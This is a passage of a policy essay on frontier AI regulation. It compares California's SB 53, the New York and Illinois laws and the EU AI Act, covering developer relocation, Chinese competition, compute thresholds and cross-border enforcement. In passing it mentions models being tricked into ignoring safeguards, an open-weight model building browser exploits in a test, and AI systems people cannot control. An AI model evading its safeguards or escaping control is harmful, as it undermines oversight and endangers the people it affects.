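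Approval may soon be a formal requirement too. By early December, members of Congress had introduced three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every covered release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Only two months earlier, Trump had presented outside reviews as part of a voluntary accord.

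So the prediction that voluntary oversight would grow stricter looks fairly accurate, but it is less clear that voluntary review caused the change. The June restrictions on Anthropic rested on existing export-control law, and The Next Web says they followed a warning to the Treasury Secretary from Amazon's chief executive, not a report required by a disclosure rule. Frazier and Rozenshtein reach the opposite conclusion to Sacks, arguing that without settled rules, officials would make demands case by case and might overreact after a serious attack.

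### Smaller developers and Chinese open-weight models

Some opponents think that regulation would weaken American competition from within. Garekar reports two responses to Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down and accept outside scrutiny. Sacks said it smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. Trump took nearly the opposite view, calling the warnings a hoax and saying that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

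The suspicion of self-interest has some basis. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein raise a related concern about the May draft, which would have helped officials choose the "trusted partners" that received a model early. Companies left off the list might have been slower to prepare for new cyberattacks.

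But disclosure rules would widen the gap between large and small American developers only if they imposed significant costs on the small ones, and the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold spares those developers most of the duties. The capture argument is stronger against a licence that every developer needs, since a large company can more easily afford lawyers and delays.

Chinese open-weight models might gain most directly if American companies could not release their best models. RANE warned after the June restrictions that limits on public release and export threatened to hand Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing models abroad. This would happen only if the Chinese models were good enough for customers and the restrictions lasted long enough for those customers to switch. Customers who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever happens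 to the supplier.

The Trump administration is worried enough about Chinese models to consider a disclosure rule. In November, officials discussed requiring American companies to disclose publicly their use of Chinese AI, to discourage them from relying on it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). That rule would apply to the companies that use the models, not to frontier developers.

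### Slowdown, approval and disclosure

Politicians use the China argument against three different policies: a pause in development, a requirement for government approval, and a duty to disclose. On September 13, for example, Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", and warned that regulation could "smother American innovation" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he repeated to reporters that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge, and in the same conversation said that AI needed independent auditors and "transparency from the people who are developing this" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

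The table sets out where the main holders stand on each policy.

| Speaker | Slowdown | Approval before release | Disclosure or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Opposes it | Signed an order that disclaims it, though his administration has restricted particular releases | Revoked Biden's compulsory reporting; signed an order for voluntary review |
| Johnson | Opposes a moratorium; companies may slow themselves | Says companies can regulate themselves | Wants transparency and independent auditors |
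| Sacks | Says companies may slow themselves without government permission | Opposes an "FDA for AI" | Accepts a voluntary 30-day review |
| Loesel | Does not address it | Opposes it | Supports voluntary testing by CAISI |
| Frazier, 2025 testimony | Does not address it | Wants federal, not state, rules on development | Accepts state disclosure duties in particular contexts |

Trump comes closest to using the China argument against disclosure itself. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which required disclosure but not approval. Loesel says that Trump saw the requirement as a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China. By September 2026 his position was less clear. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when asked about the calls for a slowdown, he blamed "negative forces"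 for raising things that would not happen, but also said "we can put guardrails". Sixteen days later he announced the voluntary accord with the companies.

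## The replies, and the case for common rules

Defenders of disclosure rules need not deny that a heavy enough rule could drive companies away or slow them down. They argue that the actual rules are too light to do so, and reach too far for a company to escape by moving. The argument has four steps:

1. The rules bind only a few of the largest developers, so most AI companies have nothing to escape.
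2. Those developers have already promised to do most of what the rules require, so complying costs them little extra.
3. The rules bind any company that does business in the market, so a company that moves away must still comply.
4. A developer that moves therefore pays for the move and saves nothing, unless it also gives up its customers.

Senator Wiener made much of this argument in August 2024, after OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would send engineers out of California. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. He also said it only required large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", namely test their models for catastrophic risks. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* quotes his complaint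 that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is a fair reply to OpenAI, which had not named a duty that would make anyone leave, but it does not answer Andreessen Horowitz, which had named the kill switch and doubted that California could enforce the bill beyond its borders.

The argument still holds if one step fails, because moving is pointless when the rule either has wide reach or costs very little to comply with. But a company can also stay where it is and withhold a product, and the defenders then have to show that complying costs less than the market is worth.

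Because the rules cover few firms, startups have little reason to leave, but a state that depends on a few large developers could still lose a great deal if one of them left.

### What the companies had already promised

The claim that the rules add little cost has support from companies that must follow them. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended SB 1047 likely presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". The bill required developers to write safety and security protocols, and Anthropic pointed out that it, Google and OpenAI already had similar policies. It still thought the law would be useful because some companies had no such policy, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its practices. So the added cost would fall mainly on companies that had promised little or did not keep their promises.

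Anthropic supported the bill with reservations. It thought the legislature had met its requests for changes about halfway. It still worried that a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that incident-reporting deadlines were too short. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the state enforced the law with restraint. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had been slow to take the risk of needless burdens seriously.

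OpenAI's change of position is more striking. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and warned of departures. By June 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it was describing the California, New York and Illinois laws as a "meaningful consensus" that Congress should build on. It wants a federal law to require yearly outside audits. It also says that liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors from responsibility", although liability was the main complaint against SB 1047. The 2024 warning may still have been right, since the state laws OpenAI now praises are much milder than the bill it opposed. But a company seems unlikely to leave to avoid duties it is asking Congress to impose.

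Still, a promise that a company can revise is less of a burden than a law that it can't change. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that if the company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. For this reason, he preferred transparency to detailed rules in 2025, when Anthropic supported SB 53. The company also backed the New York and Illinois laws. All three laws let developers write their own frameworks, which reduces the problem he describes.

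Ziosi and colleagues defend the same design as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in policies that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies disclose evidence now, which legislators can use to write better rules later. This is an argument that disclosure is worth its cost, whatever that cost turns out to be. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three organizations have a stake in the outcome. Ziosi and colleagues also write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", as opponents who fear a slide towards approval have predicted.

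Support for disclosure now extends to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favours light regulation. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. But when the White House was considering the stricter idea of drug-style approval that spring, an AEI commentary rejected it, arguing that "AI models are not drugs".

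### Whether dropping rules wins a race

The replies so far deal mainly with the worry about developers leaving. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, responds to the objection that rules would help China. He argues that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow innovation substantially, and racing without them leaves the country safer overall. He thinks all three are false.

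Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that such a short-lived advantage is not worth a permanent loss of safety. Sacks also sees a thin lead but concludes that the United States must hurry. They disagree about whether a small lead at the right moment could become permanent, and past changes in the gap cannot settle that question.

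Much of the research on innovation that Abiri relies on concerns environmental regulation, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That is useful evidence about factories, but an AI developer may care about a delay of weeks that a carmaker would hardly notice. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. The example shows that rules can help an industry grow, but because BYD is Chinese, it does little to reassure anyone worried about which country's industry will grow.

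His security argument is that deregulation spreads dangers no country can contain. These are cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that people cannot control. A country that reaches these capabilities first is still exposed to the dangers.

Abiri argues against removing oversight wholesale, which is a much larger step than declining to pass a disclosure law, so his security argument applies less directly to laws like SB 53.

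### Amodei's proposal to block unsafe models

Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In his June essay, he says that transparency was the right approach when the dangers were hard to specify, but that the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities showed that the risks had arrived. He now wants the government to treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

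Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks arrive sooner. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

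This goes well beyond disclosure and is in effect an approval rule. The defence of disclosure laws does not apply to it, because companies' voluntary safety protocols left release decisions to them. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that a regulator for AI would be like a "DMV", the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He added that it would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

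Amodei's own essay gives some reason to take the queues seriously. He notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulators, and warns that a flood of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload" the system. He says his greater worry is delay for the products of AI and danger for AI itself. That position is coherent, but a testing agency could fall behind on AI models too, and the essay sets no time limit for the tests.

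OpenAI's blueprint would limit delay more directly, by setting a deadline. It would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing centre, before public release, but only once CAISI had the staff and expertise. If CAISI missed the deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, though the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The drawback is that a developer could release a dangerous model that CAISI had warned against or had not finished testing.

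Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also published a plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agree on independent testing and a US-led body but disagree about Washington's role. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants safeguards on any government attempt to restrict a model, including judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

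In answering the China objection, Amodei agrees with Sacks that the American lead is important. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He wants to protect the lead by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and he credits existing export controls with much of the American advantage. He and Sacks disagree over whether chip controls gain the United States more time than testing would lose. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei went further in September and urged companies to slow frontier development, and that other major developers backed him.

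### The case for one national rule

A third group accepts some disclosure but objects to rules that differ from state to state. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and says that any federal framework must preempt, or override, state law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recalls that Trump made the same demand in November 2025, saying that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

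The White House first tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Its executive order of December 2025 set up the task force to challenge those laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update reports that the proposed framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them enforce general child-protection laws.

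Neither document is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, believes the administration has no power to override state law on its own. Federal pressure may still work. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

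Critics can't easily argue that the same law both drives developers away and adds to a patchwork of state rules. A company can escape a law based on location by moving, but it faces only one such law at a time. When laws instead apply wherever a company sells its products, it may have to follow many states' rules, and moving doesn't help. Only a company with substantial operations in several states could have both problems.

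The states have also converged. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over SB 1047, legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less, and that bills in California, New York and Michigan overlapped in several important ways. New York later amended its law to match California's more closely. Because the laws set minimum duties, a company can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest. If it reports every critical incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois will require, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. It must still file with three states, but that is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

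OpenAI treats this convergence as a reason for a federal law. Under what it calls "reverse federalism", states work out a common approach, Congress adopts it, and the federal law displaces state rules on the same risks. The convergence makes a federal law easier to write but less urgent. The better argument for acting now is that state rules could diverge again. New York's office can add requirements without a new vote, and other states may write their own laws. CSIS warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often obstructed legislation.

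The content of a national rule is still unsettled. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would impose federal disclosure duties and restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from putting new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In return, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), the government could issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the state laws' maximum for a first violation.

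In November Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. That would satisfy some people who distrust a weak national standard, but it would let differences between states return. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants states to keep their full authority until Congress has put a strong federal framework into effect. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, and Congress had still not passed a preemption law by late November. Wiener and Anthropic had both doubted in 2024 that Congress would act in time.

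If Congress passes a uniform law, no developer will have a reason to move between states to escape disclosure. That would remove much of the relocation problem if Encina was right that companies would find other states more attractive than foreign countries. But a company could still move abroad, and Chinese developers would gain or lose very little. The law would directly help American companies compete with them only by saving a little time on duplicate filings. A national law with compulsory testing could slow American companies more than the three state laws do now.

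### Common rules between countries

Common rules across countries would discourage companies from moving abroad in the same way, because they would gain less by choosing one allied country over another. OpenAI wants democracies to develop "compatible safety frameworks" and audits that several governments would accept. Amodei argues that coordinated standards would be more effective and less burdensome for companies. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, also call for rules that are "international in scope".

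American developers have already made some progress toward common rules by signing the EU's Code of Practice and cooperating with Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments are further apart, since the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American states' do. A single set of rules would require Europe to drop some duties or the United States to add some. Governments could also agree on weak rules. Abiri describes the Trump administration pressing allies to deregulate, and if they all did so, companies would have no reason to move between them and very little to disclose.

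China is the harder case, because rules that only democracies adopt do not bind developers who sell mainly in China. Amodei proposes making membership in the democratic group valuable. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit less friendly countries willing to meet the group's standards. The offer would attract China only if it badly needed the chips and believed the United States would supply them. Until then, the chip controls would protect the American lead, but the common rules would not slow Chinese developers.

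## How many developers the rules cover

The reply that start-ups have no reason to leave depends on which thresholds legislators set and which companies have crossed them. Although the thresholds are public, most of the figures needed to identify those companies are not.

### The thresholds

The three state laws apply in full only to a company that exceeds both the computing threshold (10^26 operations) and the revenue threshold ($500 million a year). A company that exceeds only the computing threshold must provide the short report on each new model and, according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, report serious incidents. A company that exceeds only the revenue threshold has no duties under these laws.

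The computing test covers all of a model's training, including pretraining, in which the model first learns from a huge body of text, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for everything after it would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither amount exceeds it alone.

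A cluster of 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. It would need less than ten days to perform 10^25, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

The EU threshold is also lower in that it has no revenue test, so a start-up that trains a model with 10^25 operations has the same kinds of duties as Google. CSIS explains that the EU also places lighter duties, covering technical documentation and copyright, on developers of models trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

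A developer can dispute the EU's presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission then decides, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in that decision, according to its guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The number of developers under the EU's stricter rules therefore depends partly on officials' judgment, whereas in the three states it depends on two numbers.

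### Why the published counts conflict

In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations, using estimates of AI models' computation from the research group Epoch AI. The three were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also says that no current model meets the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. If so, the law would cover no one, because a company must meet both the computing and revenue thresholds. Epoch had already estimated that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The Brookings estimate seems to count big companies that build advanced models, and the five it names do not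 include Grok 3's developer, xAI, which has the clearest claim to have passed the computing threshold.

Epoch's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. The 33 are nearly twice the CSIS total of about eighteen, from an earlier date. Part of the difference may come from eight models on Epoch's list that have no numerical estimate and were included because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

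The two counts also differ on which developers were above California's threshold in mid-2025. Epoch's figures put xAI and Anthropic above it, while CSIS counts xAI and OpenAI. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, above it. Epoch calls the Opus 4 estimate "speculative" and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. CSIS may have used a later estimate for GPT-4.5.

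These disagreements are hard to avoid when developers do not publish their totals. Where a company has disclosed its training data and model size, or its chips and training time, Epoch can calculate the computation. Otherwise it often estimates the computation from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to computation for models whose totals it knows, then reads off the computation that a new model's score implies. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to move the estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

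Estimates are least certain for the companies that matter most. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Hannah Ritchie, 2026) says that outside estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough one. Companies know their own totals because they need them for regulators. The state laws do not require them to publish the number, though *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) argues that they should have to.

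Companies that publish totals would still need to explain how they counted. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their precision, and chips can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals on opposite sides of the threshold if one used lower-precision operations.

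### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading developer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," wrote Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. At almost the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, and many of them far less. The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

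By McCandlish's account, most of this year's Claude models did not exceed 10^26 operations, which leaves room for exceptions. A reply to that post argued that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could well have used more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed about 10^27 for Mythos, based on the company's overall supply of chips. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer, so the company is probably covered. But it would have to publish SB 53's report only for the models above the threshold, so a count of covered companies can overstate how many releases the law reaches.

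Europe should eventually provide a better count, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026 to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not publish a full list of recipients, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis. Not all of them develop models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the office put additional questions to those that do. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice.

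### The forecasts

The most widely repeated forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected about ten models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch projected the size of each year's largest training run from chip spending, chip improvements and the length of training, which together implied 4.6-fold annual growth. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed the threshold.

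Two other scenarios give a sense of the uncertainty.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | Spending on the largest runs levels off |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | Past trends continue |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | Spending booms and spreads to more developers |

So far the count seems to be running below the median forecast. CSIS found three models in May 2026, whereas Epoch had expected about ten by January. Some of the shortfall may be missing data, since nobody can count a model without an estimate of its computation. But McCandlish's disclosure suggests that developers have also learned to build better models with less computation than Epoch's trend implied. Thirty models by next month looks too high, although the evidence that would settle the question is not public.

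Epoch's forecast is a count of models, so it does not justify Baker Botts's inference that the law will soon reach "far more companies". One company can account for many models, and the total is cumulative, so a model from 2025 still counts in 2030. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The revenue test would also exempt any newcomer with less than $500 million in sales from the main duties. However, the number of reports could grow faster than the number of models, because Epoch counted a model and its later variants as one, while Brookings says that a developer must publish a new report when it modifies a frontier model.

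Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 operations will cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

Epoch concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. If the legislature does nothing and training keeps getting cheaper, the computing test will exclude fewer companies over time, and the revenue test will be the main protection for small ones.

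### Four developers under each law

The figures below are invented, and the example assumes that each company offers its model in the three states and the EU. The example does not address how well the laws can be enforced against a foreign company.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Computation for its largest model | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American lab | $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties |
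| Start-up | $20 million | 4 × 10^24 | None | Basic duties |
| Large Chinese technology group | $100 billion | 8 × 10^25 | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| Small Chinese lab with an efficient open-weight model | $50 million | 5 × 10^24 | None | Basic duties, with fewer for open-source models, unless the Commission designates it |

The large Chinese group has no duties under the state laws because it hasn't used enough computation, not because it is Chinese. If its next model used more than 10^26 operations, it would have the same duties as the American lab. Chinese developers were in roughly this position in mid-2025. Epoch's list includes four Chinese models, from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, with estimates between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold and below California's.

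If investors paid for a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the start-up would also become a frontier developer the day the run began. With $20 million in revenue, it would still avoid the safety framework and the risk summaries. In Europe, a run of just over 10^25 operations would subject it to the full systemic-risk duties, whatever its revenue. Epoch estimates that the French start-up Mistral used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train Mistral Large 2, which would put it over that threshold.

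### Capable models below the line

The small Chinese lab and the start-up have the same legal position in the table, even if the lab's model is far more dangerous. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below California's threshold in 2025. CAISI, the federal testing centre, nevertheless found them much easier to hijack or to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

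Training computation is also only a rough guide to ability among the largest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Open-weight models have also become capable enough to worry about. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each. They do not give its training computation, so it is unclear whether it is above the threshold.

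When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. An early version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with risky smaller developers, though adding them would have required a further law. The final text left this out. Michigan's bill would instead cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million across its models in a year, which could catch a cheap model from a company with a large research budget.

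The gap also gives companies a way to avoid the rules without moving. Brookings reports a worry that some companies will keep their models just below 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Staying under the revenue limit is difficult because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Staying under the computing limit may need no planning, if efficient training already keeps most new models below it. This weakens the law, but it also weakens the prediction that the law will drive developers out, since a company that can avoid the rules by training efficiently has little reason to pay for a move.

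### Start-ups and the largest developers

The three state laws cover between two and eight large companies, depending on the count, which is good evidence against the claim that start-ups will leave to avoid them. Brookings reports that some venture investors worry customers and funders will come to expect the same paperwork from small companies. That could cost start-ups money, but they would face the same expectations if they moved to Texas. The argument is weaker for the EU, where a start-up may have to meet all the requirements.

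Even though the rules cover few companies, losing one could matter. If they cover six, one departure removes a sixth of them, and the loss could be greater if one of the largest left. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A small group of very large companies can also bargain with a governor in a way that hundreds of start-ups cannot.

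The small number of companies covered also doesn't answer the objection that the rules would help China. The companies above the threshold include most of those responsible for the American lead, so a rule that slowed only them could still shrink that lead.

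## Whether the rules reach developers based elsewhere

A developer cannot avoid disclosure rules by moving if the rules still apply to it afterwards. Senator Wiener argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would still apply to developers that left California, while Andreessen Horowitz doubted that the state could enforce the bill beyond its borders. If a law binds American developers but cannot reach Chinese ones that sell to the same customers, the Americans must meet requirements that their Chinese competitors avoid.

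### What brings an outside developer under each law

The EU's rules cover companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" or outside it. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services, access through a programming interface (API) and models built into an application as ways of placing a model on the market. A company with no office, employee or server in the EU therefore comes under the Act when it first offers a model there.

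Even a developer that trained a model in Paris would mostly fall outside the Act if it never offered the model in the EU, because Article 2 excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The Act still covers some internal uses. A developer that plans to sell in the EU may have to notify the Commission during training.

New York's law covers more kinds of connection to the state. The New York State Senate's text applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Any one of these is enough, so a developer that moved its engineers from Manhattan to New Jersey would still have to comply if it kept a single customer in New York.

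The text of California's SB 53 archived by AGORA defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and deploying as making a model available to a third party. Neither definition mentions California, and the law's scope does not depend on "doing business" in the state, the phrase Wiener relied on in 2024. Read literally, SB 53 would apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou that had never had a customer in California.

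A court is unlikely to apply California's law to activity entirely outside the state. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply beyond the state's borders. That presumption could matter for a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas and kept selling to Californians. The company would probably still have to provide the report on each new model, since it would be releasing the model partly in California. But it could argue that it no longer had to give California summaries of the risks from internal use, because all of that use would take place in Texas.

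A developer that moves therefore has a better chance of partly escaping SB 53 than any of the other laws. It would gain little, because from January 2027 a large developer with customers in New York must send that state the same summaries.

### How governments can enforce the rules from a distance

The EU has the most ways to put pressure on a company based abroad. In a contested case, the Commission could use them in this order:

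1. Before offering a model in the EU, a company from outside must appoint a representative established there, under Article 54 of the EU AI Act. The representative checks the company's technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A representative that has reason to think the company is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.
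2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and set a deadline. The company or its representative must answer.
3. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or to the source code.
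4. If the tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can ask for new safeguards. Under Article 93, it can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores one of these requests. It must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

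The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A Chinese group with $100 billion in turnover could owe up to $3 billion. A Chinese lab with $50 million in turnover could owe up to €15 million, roughly a third of its revenue, because 3 percent would be only $1.5 million.

Collecting the fines is harder. A company with subsidiaries, bank accounts or paying customers in Europe risks losing assets or revenue if it doesn't pay. A company with none of these could refuse to pay and lose only its access to the EU market, because courts generally do not enforce another country's fines.

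The states have fewer tools, as the table shows.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection required | Offering the model in the EU | Not stated | Developing, deploying or operating the model partly in the state |
| Local representative | Required for most outside companies | None | None, but large developers must name three contacts |
| Power to demand more information | Yes | None in SB 53 | The state office can add reporting rules |
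| Power to test the model | Yes | No | No |
| Power to seek its withdrawal | Yes | No | No |
| Who imposes penalties | The Commission | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues; the state office for failing to register |

To sue a foreign developer, a state attorney general also needs a court with authority over the company. American courts generally require that the company has directed some business at the state. A developer with paying subscribers there would probably meet that test, but one that only ran a website residents could visit might not. New York's penalty for failing to register comes to $365,000 a year, which a large developer could afford if it did not mind the publicity.

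### The constitutional limit on state laws

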